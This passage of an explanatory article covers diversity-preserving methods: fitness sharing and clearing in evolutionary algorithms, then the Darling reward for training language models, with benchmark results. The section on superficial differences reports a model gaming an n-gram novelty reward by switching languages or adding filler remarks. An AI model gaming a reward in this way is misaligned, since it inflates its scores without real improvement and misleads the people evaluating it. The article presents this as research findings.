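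With three or more solutions, sharing finds both peaks even if they all start on the same hill. Once two have reached the top, sharing pushes the third back down and toward the other hill. The program has to accept lower average quality during this crossing, when the third solution scores about half as much as the other two.

Sharing becomes less reliable when a program creates several solutions at once. Sudholt reports that a population of two that makes two new solutions per round almost always ends up with both on one peak. With six or more new solutions per round, the population can lose a peak it has already found, because so many copies split the score that slightly worse neighbors overtake them.

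The proof for sharing also relies on a convenient measure of similarity, the number of yeses, which is exactly what distinguishes the two hills. A related rule, clearing, can instead measure similarity by the number of choices on which two solutions differ. The best solution in each neighborhood keeps its full score and all the others are set to zero, so they wander at random until some reach new areas. The proof for clearing requires a population of at least n²/4 for n choices, or 2,500 solutions for 100 choices, and nearly all of them search at random.

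Different solutions can also be useful because they can be combined into better ones. In another problem Sudholt describes, a program colors the points of a branching tree black or white and scores a point for every link between two points of the same color. It can get stuck with one half of the tree black and the other white, because improving the score would require recoloring a whole half at once. Programs that only make random changes to single solutions need exponential time. A program that uses fitness sharing and also combines pairs of solutions needs time of order n³ at most, where n is the number of points in the tree. Sharing pushes it toward two solutions with opposite colors everywhere, and swapping one half of the tree between them then makes each solution a single color.

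### Rewarding language models for variety

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward that resembles fitness sharing. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and training made those that scored above average more likely. Their method, Darling, multiplies each answer's quality score by the fraction of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. A separate classifier model decides which answers mean the same thing.

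Suppose seven of eight answers express the same idea and have a quality of 0.9, while the eighth expresses a different idea and has a quality of 0.2. Each of the seven differs from only one of the seven others, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The eighth differs from all the others and receives the full 0.2, so training makes the worse answer more likely. If the seven were exact copies, fitness sharing would give the same rewards.

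The bonus shrinks as the rare idea becomes more common. If a model has only two ideas, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, their average rewards are equal when it uses the better one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. In this idealized case, average quality settles at 0.78 instead of 0.9. The loss in quality is smaller where answers are simply right or wrong, because a wrong answer has a quality of zero and gets no bonus for being unusual.

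The measured loss in quality was smaller than this example suggests. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged how often Llama's answers were better than those of a reference model. The last column comes from a separate test that counts answers with different meanings.

| Training | Wins on general requests | Wins on creative writing | Distinct answers per request |
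|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, no rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording, no rescaling | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning, no rescaling (Darling) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, and Darling prevented this loss. It also won more often than ordinary quality training, but much of that gain came from Li and colleagues' removal of a step that rescales the scores for each request to the same spread. This rescaling turns tiny differences between equally good answers into large rewards. Compared with quality training that also lacked the step, Darling won 2.6 percentage points more often on general requests, and the difference on creative writing was within the margin of error. The gain in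 variety depended on both changes, since rewarding different meanings while keeping the rescaling produced only 3.35 distinct answers per request.

Performance on hard requests was slightly lower, at 31.1 percent compared with 33.9 percent for ordinary quality training, though the margins of error overlap. Two earlier methods for preserving variety showed a clearer drop in performance. They produced 3.5 and 4.3 distinct answers per request, but won 3 to 5 percentage points less often on general requests than ordinary quality training.

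The mathematics results are stronger evidence that variety can improve quality, because a program can check the answers and the rescaling made little difference there. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B solved 23.4 percent on a single attempt after quality training and 26.9 percent after training with Darling. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right was 53.4 percent after quality training and 61.0 percent after Darling. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider exploration during training. A model that keeps trying different approaches has more chances to find one that works.

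### When the difference is superficial

A model can earn a higher variety score without producing more ideas. Li and colleagues tested a simpler reward that counted sequences of four words or word pieces found in no other answer. On the mathematics problems, the model learned to switch to another language or add remarks about how difficult the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell to 22.5 percent, lower than with quality training alone. The TwoMax rule against exact copies has the same weakness, since near-copies can satisfy it. An entropy bonus has a similar problem because it also rewards a model for spreading its probability over different wordings of one idea.

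A reward for diversity is harder to exploit when it judges meaning, but someone still has to decide which differences count. In one test, a user asked for a single place to shop for a leather wallet, with no explanation. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. Three stores are more useful than one, but every answer included several reasons the user hadn't wanted. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but a shopper who wanted only a name would see a repetition.

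For mathematics, another language model labeled the classifier's training examples. If that model tends to treat two different alternatives as the same, the reward won't protect both, and training could still remove one.

Darling also protects only the diversity within a model, because it compares a model's answers with one another. Two developers could both use it and end up with models that offer the same range of ideas. To make the models differ from each other, a developer would have to include other models' answers in the comparison. This would sometimes train a model to avoid a good answer because a competitor's model already gives it.
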